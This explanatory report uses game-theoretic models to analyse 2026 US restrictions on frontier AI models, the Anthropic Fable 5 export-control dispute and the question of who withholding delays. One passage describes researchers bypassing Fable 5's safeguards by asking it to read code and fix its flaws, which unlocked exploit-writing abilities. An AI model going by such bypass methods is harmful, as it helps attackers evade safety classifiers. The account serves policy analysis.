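# How AI developers and rival states respond when a government restricts access to frontier models: game-theoretic models and evidence

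## Access restrictions and the games they create

An access restriction is any government measure that limits who may use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, develop these models. Until recently, these developers mostly decided who could use their models and when access began. Governments have begun to take over part of that decision. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used its two most advanced models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the step as unprecedented.

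A restriction also changes the behaviour of people it does not cover. A developer that expects one may hurry a release, or keep quiet about what its next model can do. Its competitors may gain its customers. A foreign government may try to steal the model, or fund one of its own. Each choice depends on what the others are likely to do, and game theory is the mathematical study of such choices.

### What a government can restrict

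Most controls so far have restricted chips and computing power. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tightened its controls on selling them to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, a gap that a November 2026 rule addresses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

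Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or permission. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 removed the classification for weights from the regulations.

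Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. In three advisory opinions, the last from 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, as long as no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. Lawfare, a site on national-security law, takes the bill as a sign that the House thought the department lacked the power to regulate remote access, but in June the department acted as if it already had that power.

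A government can also delay a release until it has examined the model. Chinese law requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before deployment. According to Lawfare, more than 700 generative models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The American process is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it disclaims any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the disclaimer means little because developers had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The text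 of the framework might settle part of that dispute, but the administration had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

The narrowest instrument is a list of approved users. Two weeks after its order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for one of the two models for users listed in an annex to its letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released a new model to a short list of partners with government approval, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

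A government can lift any of these restrictions at short notice, but how easily it can reimpose one depends on whether users have the model's weights. If the model is hosted, the developer can end access by closing accounts or removing users from the approved list, though users keep what they have already learned from it, such as software flaws they found. The same is true of a model released after a review, provided that the developer offers it only as a hosted service. Once a copy of the weights is outside the developer's control, no order can bring it back, and if the developer published them for anyone to download, there is no specific person or organization to order.

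Chips are an intermediate case. They stay where the buyer put them, but under the November rule, chips already operating in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This gives Washington a legal claim over the chips, but whether it also gives Washington control depends on the data centre's owner.

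In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that this kind of irreversibility is a reason for governments to act early. The spread of hardware or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could make later restraint impossible. He recommends taking precautions that sacrifice little now, since nobody may be able to tell when that point has come. This is a good argument for keeping options open, but restrictions also have permanent effects. A developer does not get back the weeks it lost, and a customer who has moved to a substitute (another way to get an adequate version of the same capability) may never return.

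### Who plays, and over what

The restricting government usually moves first. In practice, this is the United States or China, because the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to a figure cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The restricted developer wants revenue and a lead over its competitors, but it also wants to avoid a disaster that would be attributed to it. Whether competing developers gain or lose depends on whether the rule also covers them.

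The rival state competes with the restricting government and is a target of the restriction. Allied states and foreign customers are usually not targets, but they can still lose access. Attackers would use a strong model to break into computer systems, while defenders, such as a bank's security staff, would use it to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how each developer sets its own access terms ad hoc. It warns that without a common standard, each may have to bargain with the government alone. Some firms would then face more pressure than others.

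Most of the consequences depend on release, disclosure and leakage. Release is the developer's decision about when to make a model available, to whom and in what form. Disclosure is its decision about what to tell the government about a model that outsiders cannot yet test. Leakage is the spread of a restricted capability through theft, copying, resale of access or insiders. It results from how much the developer spends on security and how hard other people try to get the capability.

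### The waiting game

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that would help attackers. Each can release its model early or wait while defenders repair the flaws it would expose. The payoffs below are invented numbers for what each outcome is worth to a developer, including money, reputation and worry.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
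| **A releases early** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by releasing early. Releasing early is therefore A's best response (the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does) to either move. B faces the same payoffs, so both release early and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

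That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A developer that switched to waiting would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by no longer waiting. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma.

Talking it over does not help much. A can promise to wait, but B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise. A lacks commitment, a way of binding itself so that B can rely on the promise. Even commitment would not be enough here, because if A bound itself to wait, B would take the 4.

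When a government sets an access rule that binds competing developers, it creates a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond after seeing the commitment. Analysts solve the game backwards, first working out how the developers would respond to each possible rule and then which rule the government would choose given those responses.

| Rule | What the developers do | A's payoff | B's payoff |
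|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Both release early | 1 | 1 |
| A must wait | A waits, B releases early | 0 | 4 |
| Both must wait | Both wait | 3 | 3 |

Each developer's payoff is 2 higher when a rule makes both wait than when there is no rule. A developer may therefore act in its own interest by asking the government to restrict it, but only if its competitor must wait too. If the rule applies only to A, A does worse than with no rule, while B still releases early and gets 4. B prefers a rule on both to no rule, but it most prefers a rule on A alone.

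The table includes only the developers' payoffs. Defenders might gain a great deal from the wait, and customers might pay for an older model for longer. A developer's preference for a common rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule serves the public.

The table also does not show that developers actually ask for a rule that holds everyone back. In June 2026, heads of frontier developers resented losing time, Semafor reports, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called his company's limited launch "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress reproduces. Their reaction is consistent with the game, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faced a rule that held back every competitor. It is equally consistent with waiting being worth less to them than the 3 in the table, even when everyone waits.

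Any penalty above 1 makes waiting the best response, because releasing early gains a developer 1 whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). If the government catches only half of the early releases, perhaps because some go quietly to selected customers, the penalty has to exceed 2. A purely voluntary framework carries no penalty, so it doesn't change the game unless developers expect the government to punish a refusal by other means. The Center for American Progress says developers now expect such punishment.

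Setting the right penalty is harder for a government that cannot see the payoffs. Suppose A's unreleased model is much stronger than outsiders think, and being the only one to release would give A a payoff of 6. A penalty of 2 looks large enough from outside, but A would still release, because it would be left with 4 rather than the 3 it would get from waiting. The right penalty depends on what the model can do, which is A's private information, meaning something one player knows and another does not.

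Developers must also believe that the rule will last. Restrictions on hosted models are easy to impose partly because they are easy to lift, and a developer that expects a rule to lapse within weeks will plan for that. Broad, binding American legislation does not look close. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which argues for such laws, concedes that the president opposes them and that overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The difficulty is worse between two states, since there is no government above them to make them wait.

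### What the numbers can and cannot do

The case for enforcement depends on whether a developer gains more from releasing alone than from both developers waiting. Suppose releasing alone has a payoff of 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers would not switch for a lead of a few weeks. Waiting is then the best response to waiting, and releasing is still the best response to releasing. The game now has two equilibria, and each developer needs only some assurance that the other will wait. People who disagree about a mandatory wait may well be disagreeing about how these two payoffs compare.

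Repetition also matters, because developers release new models again and again. Suppose each developer waits until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round. Releasing early first earns 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, while continuing to wait earns 3 in every round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, waiting is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. Developers with a moderate concern for the future could therefore hold back without government involvement. But if a single early release might decide the race permanently, there may be no later round in which to punish it, and both developers again have reason to release early.

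Predicting what each player will do often requires only the order of the payoffs. If the payoff of 4 were 400, both developers would still release in the single-round game, but the penalty needed to stop them would rise from just over 1 to just over 397. Setting a fine or the number of days in a waiting period therefore requires measured payoffs, which nobody has.

More elaborate models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) calculates how long selected defenders should have a new model before its wider release. To get a single answer, it assumes that attackers and defenders see everything, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the game covers one release cycle. Its figures for what each side can do with a given model come from a structured elicitation procedure rather than direct measurement, and it leaves competition between developers to later work. It concludes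 that a developer may choose too short a wait because it weighs its private cost of delay against the benefit to defenders. That conclusion depends little on precise figures, but there are not yet data to estimate how much too short the wait would be.

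## The United States restrictions of 2026 as a bargaining game

On 2 June 2026 the US government invited developers to let it examine their strongest models before release, and said they could decline. Ten days later it forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Any developer invited since then knows this, and its answer depends partly on whether it thinks the government would do something similar again.

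### From Mythos Preview to the order of 12 June

Anthropic restricted its own model first. In April, it gave a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to companies and agencies it had chosen, so that they could repair their systems. The programme was called Project Glasswing. Some accounts confuse this Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which came out in June. The law firm HSF Kramer, for instance, says Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April. Chow (2026) distinguishes the two in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

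Meanwhile, the administration was arguing over how much to demand of developers. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Lobbying also reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

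Under the order that Trump did sign, on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give officials early access and work with them to choose the first outside users. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but in the text printed in the Federal Register, that disclaimer covers only the section on model releases. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

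Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

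Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that something it exports now needs a licence. The chip maker Nvidia had received such letters about sales to China. Mayer Brown's lawyers set out the two legal grounds in a briefing on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

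The lawyers find a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do, but they know of no precedent for extending that worry to every foreigner in the world. They also question whether a model is legally "technology". The term covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter named no such item.

Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department applied its legal theory to Anthropic, which chose to negotiate, so the department has not had to defend that theory against Anthropic in court.

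### Recklessness or a narrow bypass

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. According to press reports that Mayer Brown's lawyers cite, a US company told senior officials that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

A senior administration official said that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

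Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, said that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said that the flaws found in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It argued that a standard strict enough to require the recall of Fable 5 would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

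In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could write the same demonstration. It had nevertheless trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers), which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

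The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Officials complained about how Anthropic reacted, and Anthropic answered that the flaw was small. Both could be right, since a company can be careless about a minor problem. The technical evidence is more detailed than the evidence about conduct, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The complaint about conduct comes from an official whom Lawrence does not name.

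Other developers could draw different lessons depending on whose account is right. If the officials are right, a developer can lower its risk by responding quickly and seriously when the government complains. A developer can do less if Anthropic is right. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can rule out narrow bypasses.

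### The settlement and what followed

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit access to approved partners, and Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. Customers were reportedly approved one by one, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found the criteria unclear.

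OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June. It described the arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's position. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was accepting a short-term step because this looked like the best route to a wider release within weeks, and that it did not want such a process to become the default. One would expect such statements from a developer that had compared the consequences of agreeing and refusing and disliked both.

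Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic came the same day. It let listed users have Mythos 5 again, and also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the department lifted both controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

The department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published four commitments. First, it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas of national security, and to their safeguards, and Anthropic staff would help the testers. Second, it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and share its threat intelligence before publishing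 it. Third, it would set aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. Fourth, it would help write a common, voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued earlier work, so outsiders cannot tell how much the shutdown added.

By mid-July the administration had reportedly gone further and was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these decisions. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies alone decide their timing and scope.

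The denial and the reports conflict less than they seem to, because the June order already provides for officials and developers to choose early users together. If a developer never overrules an official's objection, the official has a veto in practice, even though the developer formally decides.

### The legal position in December 2026

Lutnick's letter did not use the one export control that the United States had written for AI models, the Biden administration's control on model weights (4E091), published in the Federal Register in January 2025. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that by then officials had orders not to enforce it. The control stayed in the regulations, unused, for another eighteen months. It would have done little to restrict access to Fable 5 anyway, because it covered transfers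 of weights and Fable 5's users never received any.

The Commerce Department removed 4E091, its control on model weights, in the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule restricts the remote use of chips in foreign data centres, although the department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of the department's authority. The government gave up its control on weights but claimed more authority over remote services, and the June letter had depended on a similar claim.

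Two voluntary arrangements remain. The first is the review framework under the June order, which officials finalised in August. The second is an accord between the White House and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on how the companies supervise their own models. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

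| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Can the government use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on model weights | Removed on 19 November | No |
| Licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lifted on 30 June | No |
| Review framework under the June order | Final since August, voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Voluntary, covers internal controls and audits | No |
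| A new letter to a single company | Possible, on contested legal grounds | Yes |

An American developer therefore faces requests, and possibly a letter if it refuses them, rather than a standing licence requirement written for models.

### A voluntary agreement backed by a threat

Suppose a developer would lose 3 units, mostly in time, by accepting a review, and 40 if the government imposed a control after launch. The units are invented, as in the waiting game. If the developer refuses the review, its expected loss is 40*p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the government imposing the control. It agrees when 40*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* is above 7.5%. A developer may therefore agree even if it thinks the government probably wouldn't act.

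This assumes that agreeing makes the developer safe, which Anthropic's experience puts in doubt. Let *q* be the chance that the government imposes a control even if the developer agrees. The expected loss from agreeing is then 3 + 40*q*, and the developer agrees only if *p* is more than 7.5 percentage points above *q*. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 45%, the expected loss is 20 from refusing and 21 from agreeing, so the developer refuses despite the very large threat. A government that wants cooperation therefore has to treat developers that agree noticeably better than those that refuse, and let them see that it does.

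The invented cost ratio of 3 to 40 is also questionable. A review can take 30 days, while Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. If a day of review cost as much as a day of shutdown, a developer would refuse the review even if punishment were certain. To get that ratio, a day of shutdown has to cost about 21 times as much as a day of review. That may be right, since a developer can keep improving its model during a review. Anthropic had to withdraw a product from a huge number of customers without knowing when it would return, although its older models stayed on sale throughout, which limited the damage.

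Economists first studied this kind of bargain in pollution control. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator that offers a firm a voluntary target under the threat of legislation. The firm accepts any target that costs it less than it expects to lose from legislation, and the two sides' bargaining power determines how demanding the target is within that range. In the present example, a developer that puts *p* at 20% expects to lose 8 by refusing, so a government in a strong position could demand the review plus further concessions worth almost 5. If the developer is in the stronger position, it can offer the least that the government will accept, which may protect the public less than a law would have.

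The June settlement looks more like a government bargaining from a strong position. Once the control was in force, Anthropic was bargaining over how long its loss would last, and it offered computing power and research staff that the executive order had never mentioned. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the commitments predate the dispute.

Firms can also move first. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett show how an industry can restrain itself just enough that its critics no longer find it worthwhile to fight for a law. Everyone may gain, since nobody has to spend resources on the political fight. Their data on American toxic releases fit the theory, with larger reductions going with higher membership of conservation groups, which they use to measure the threat of regulation.

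Anthropic's proposal for a common scale of jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, resembles this strategy. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. If officials adopted the scale, a narrow bypass like Amazon's would presumably score too low to justify a recall.

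The comparison with pollution has limits. Critics of a polluting firm must organise and win over a legislature, which takes years and gives the firm time to act first, whereas Lutnick needed only to send a letter. A regulator can also measure a firm's emissions directly, but it depends largely on the developer for information about an unreleased model.

### When the threat is credible

A developer should ignore a threat that the government would not want to carry out. Checking whether a threat is of this kind starts with the last move of the game. By then, the developer has refused a review or released a model that worries officials, and the government must either impose a control or let the matter drop.

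While the models were offline, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a Marginal Revolution post, *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, listing reasons for the government to drop the restrictions. He argued that the government needs the leading developers to stay in business and would like their stock-market flotations to go well. The developers depend on foreign staff and customers, and American multinationals need good models in their offices abroad. The government wants to use access to influence other countries, so it has to grant some. It also wants to stay ahead of China. It can't easily enforce a citizens-only rule, since a foreigner can hire an American or fake citizenship, and it couldn't nationalise the developers and run them well. Meanwhile, open models, including Chinese ones, keep improving.

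Most of these losses last as long as the control does, but the security gain shrinks as the developer repairs the bypass and defenders fix their systems. The following figures are again invented.

| Week of control | Security gain | Cost to the government | Total net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The government does best by imposing the control and lifting it after two weeks. It can therefore credibly threaten to take a model offline for two weeks, but not for months. If the first week brought a security gain of only 2, with the later weeks as in the table, the control would leave the government worse off however long it lasted. The numbers are invented and others would give different lengths, so the real control's length of 18 days is not evidence for the model.

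By retreating quickly, the government weakens its next threat, because a developer that expects another quick retreat will fear the control less. If the developer loses 10 rather than 40 from two weeks offline, it agrees to a review only when *p* exceeds 30%.

But a government that acts even once changes what developers believe, because they don't know which officials will prevail. Sacks reportedly helped to stop one order in May, and Lutnick signed another in June. In November the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its chip rule. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign of a split within the government.

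Suppose that in May a developer saw a 5% chance that the government was tough and would impose a control in 80% of cases like Fable 5, and a 95% chance that it was cautious and would do so in 2% of them. The overall chance of a control was then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 5.9%. This is below the 7.5% threshold, so the developer would have refused a review. Then the government imposes a control. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the government is tough rises to 0.040/0.059, or about 68%. The chance of a control in the next similar case rises to about 55%, which is high enough for the developer to agree to a review even if it expects the control to last only two weeks.

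A control can therefore be worth imposing even when it leaves the government worse off in that one case. If the government loses 2 but the control leads later developers to accept reviews worth more than 2 in total, the government gains overall. On this view, the June order was directed partly at the rest of the industry, although nothing published shows that officials thought of it that way.

OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later fits the pattern, but a source told Axios that the company began working with the government on the release before Anthropic's shutdown. The source attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration had suddenly become stricter. Fear of receiving a letter may still have made OpenAI more accommodating.

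One of Cowen's constraints may be weakening. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that can tell foreigners from Americans could obey a foreigners-only order without shutting everyone out. The government would then lose less by imposing such an order, and the developer would lose less by refusing a review. If a foreigners-only control reduced the developer's payoff by 15, the developer would agree to a review when *p* exceeded 20%.

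### Cowen's prediction and the months after July

Cowen guessed that the government would strengthen some of its own systems, take further precautions and let the models return, perhaps with extra safeguards. The models returned 19 days after the order, with a new classifier. He also predicted that similar episodes would recur periodically, and that each one would leave both the companies and the government weaker.

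The evidence so far supports this bolder prediction less well. The GPT-5.6 preview was similar in some ways, but OpenAI agreed to it in advance and had no public product to withdraw. After July the government mostly turned to frameworks and accords. No second order forcing a developer to withdraw a released model appears to have become public by early December. One could still exist, because each of these letters goes to a single company, and the public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it.

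Five months without government action also provide little evidence of why the government didn't act. It may not have needed to, because developers believed its threat and agreed to reviews, or it may have decided that another shutdown would do too much harm. If developers no longer believed the threat, they would start refusing requests or releasing models over officials' objections. The July reports, if accurate, suggest that developers still believed it. The accord suggests the same, but more weakly, because a developer gives up little by signing it.

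The listed constraints better explain why the government retreated than why it would impose controls and retreat again. Nearly all of them are reasons to lift a control or never impose one. For the cycle to keep repeating, officials would have to forget those reasons whenever a frightening model appeared, or restricting each new model would have to bring a large security gain in the model's first week. The second condition is easy to imagine if capabilities keep growing.

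The evidence half supports Cowen's claim about weakness. Anthropic ended up with new obligations, and the government seems to have gained influence in the short run, if officials did begin choosing recipients. But in mid-July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, and Sacks called that the way to lose the race. Each further week of control protects less and does more harm as substitutes improve.

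### Case-by-case decisions and fixed rules

The analysis so far has assumed that officials decide case by case, but they could instead publish a rule, such as a score on a hacking test above which a developer must wait. Investors and executives told Axios that they would prefer this. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complains in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that it is hard to build when the requirements keep changing. Chatham House similarly says that abrupt reversals confuse markets and do nothing for security.

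The difference is largest for developers of harmless models. Suppose ten developers each have a new model, and two of the models are dangerous. Officials decide case by case, and no developer can predict how they will judge its model, so each puts the chance of a control at 20%. Each developer would lose 8 on average by refusing a review and 3 by waiting, so all ten wait and lose 30 in total. Under a published rule with a perfect test, only the developers of the two dangerous models wait, and they lose 6 in total.

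Tests are imperfect, and Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in the Axios article that developers could try to game the benchmarks. If the published test catches only one of the two dangerous models, the total loss from waiting is just 3, but the other model is released immediately. Deciding case by case adds 27 to the loss but stops that release. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed model would do. It might be if the model could help to cripple a power grid.

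Case-by-case decisions therefore make most sense when officials know little about a new kind of danger and a mistake would have very serious consequences. They make less sense once officials have seen enough cases to write down what worried them and what did not. A published rule also protects developers from officials who favour one company or are angry with another. That concern is plausible because Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department over a separate dispute.

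The review framework has some of the drawbacks of both approaches. In late July, outsiders did not know how the reviews would work, which models they would cover or whether they were truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). An official then said the text was final (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House kept the text secret, but some companies had read it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), these were mostly large companies, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

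Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but developers that haven't seen the framework can't plan around it. For them, a written rule works much like a case-by-case decision. The executive order reduces this problem a little by allowing developers to ask whether a model under development is covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The threat of a letter helps only with the first. Developers who fear the Commerce Department will submit their models, but the threat does not improve the criteria or extend the 30-day review.

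Developers would learn from a published framework what the government wants from them. They still would not know what happens if they comply and an official becomes alarmed anyway, because the June letter rested on export law, which the framework does not limit. Anthropic has asked for a process set out in statute, with the power to block unsafe releases and clear grounds for using it. Such a statute would reduce *q*, the risk that remains after a developer has cooperated, only if it also specified when the Commerce Department may no longer send a letter.

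## Whom a restriction delays

Governments restrict strong models partly to give defenders time to prepare, but most defenders lose access too. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey (2026) models this problem, starting from the point that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign competitor's model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can't.

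Commey divides the people outside the developer into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries have the means to look for substitutes. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Commey assumes the developer has finished training and faces no competitor, so the waiting game does not apply. The question is which way of releasing the model would serve the public best.

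### Discounted access

Commey assumes that, under a restriction, adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, whatever has happened so far. This rate is λ<sub>S</sub> for sophisticated adversaries and λ<sub>D</sub> for defenders, and the average wait is 1/λ. In his baseline, λ<sub>S</sub> is 0.95 a year and λ<sub>D</sub> is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

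If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates for those routes add up. In an invented example, theft contributes 0.30 to the adversaries' rate, a foreign release 0.50 and resold access 0.15, for a total of 0.95. If the developer made theft impossible, the total would fall to 0.65, and adversaries would then be slower than defenders.

To compare the two groups, Commey values early access more than late access. With a discount rate ρ, access at time *t* counts for e<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> of what it counts for today. An actor that finds a substitute at time *T* and keeps it forever therefore gets e<sup>−ρ*T*</sup>/ρ. Averaged over all the times at which a constant rate might deliver the substitute, e<sup>−ρ*T*</sup> comes to λ/(λ + ρ). The actor's discounted access is therefore

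A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Commey sets ρ at 0.35. Access under the restriction is then worth 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, to adversaries and 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, to defenders. Access from the first day would be worth 1/0.35, or about 2.86, to either group. The restriction lowers that value by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so it delays both groups, but defenders more.

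Because A rises with λ, a restriction gives adversaries greater discounted access than defenders, on average, exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. At the baseline rates, defenders still find a substitute first in about 42% of cases. The result covers only access, and Commey stresses that a restriction can favour adversaries in this sense and still be the better policy.

### The effort behind the rates

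The rates depend partly on choices, because a restriction gives people a reason to look for substitutes. In Commey's model, an actor has a background rate and can raise it through effort. Its payoff is its discounted access multiplied by the value it places on access, minus a term that grows with the square of its effort. The actor increases its effort until the gain from slightly earlier access equals the increase in that term, which always happens at exactly one level of effort.

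Suppose the background rate of finding a substitute is 0.20, each unit of effort adds 1 to the rate, and an effort of *e* reduces the payoff by *e*²/2. A defender that values access at 0.55 chooses an effort of 0.50 and reaches the baseline rate of 0.70. An adversary that values access at 1.27 chooses 0.75 and reaches 0.95. The adversary values access more than twice as much but finds a substitute only about a third faster, because each additional unit of effort reduces the payoff by more than the last and each gain in speed is worth less.

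A government can influence these choices. It could perhaps lower the defender's cost of effort by helping small organisations to run existing open models. In the same example, halving that cost would raise the defender's rate from 0.70 to about 0.90. Restricting a more dangerous model probably makes adversaries value a substitute more, and so raises their rate too.

### What a release adds by a given date

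Officials may care more about what each group can do by a particular date than about discounted access. At the baseline rates, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the model gives both groups certain access, which adds 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

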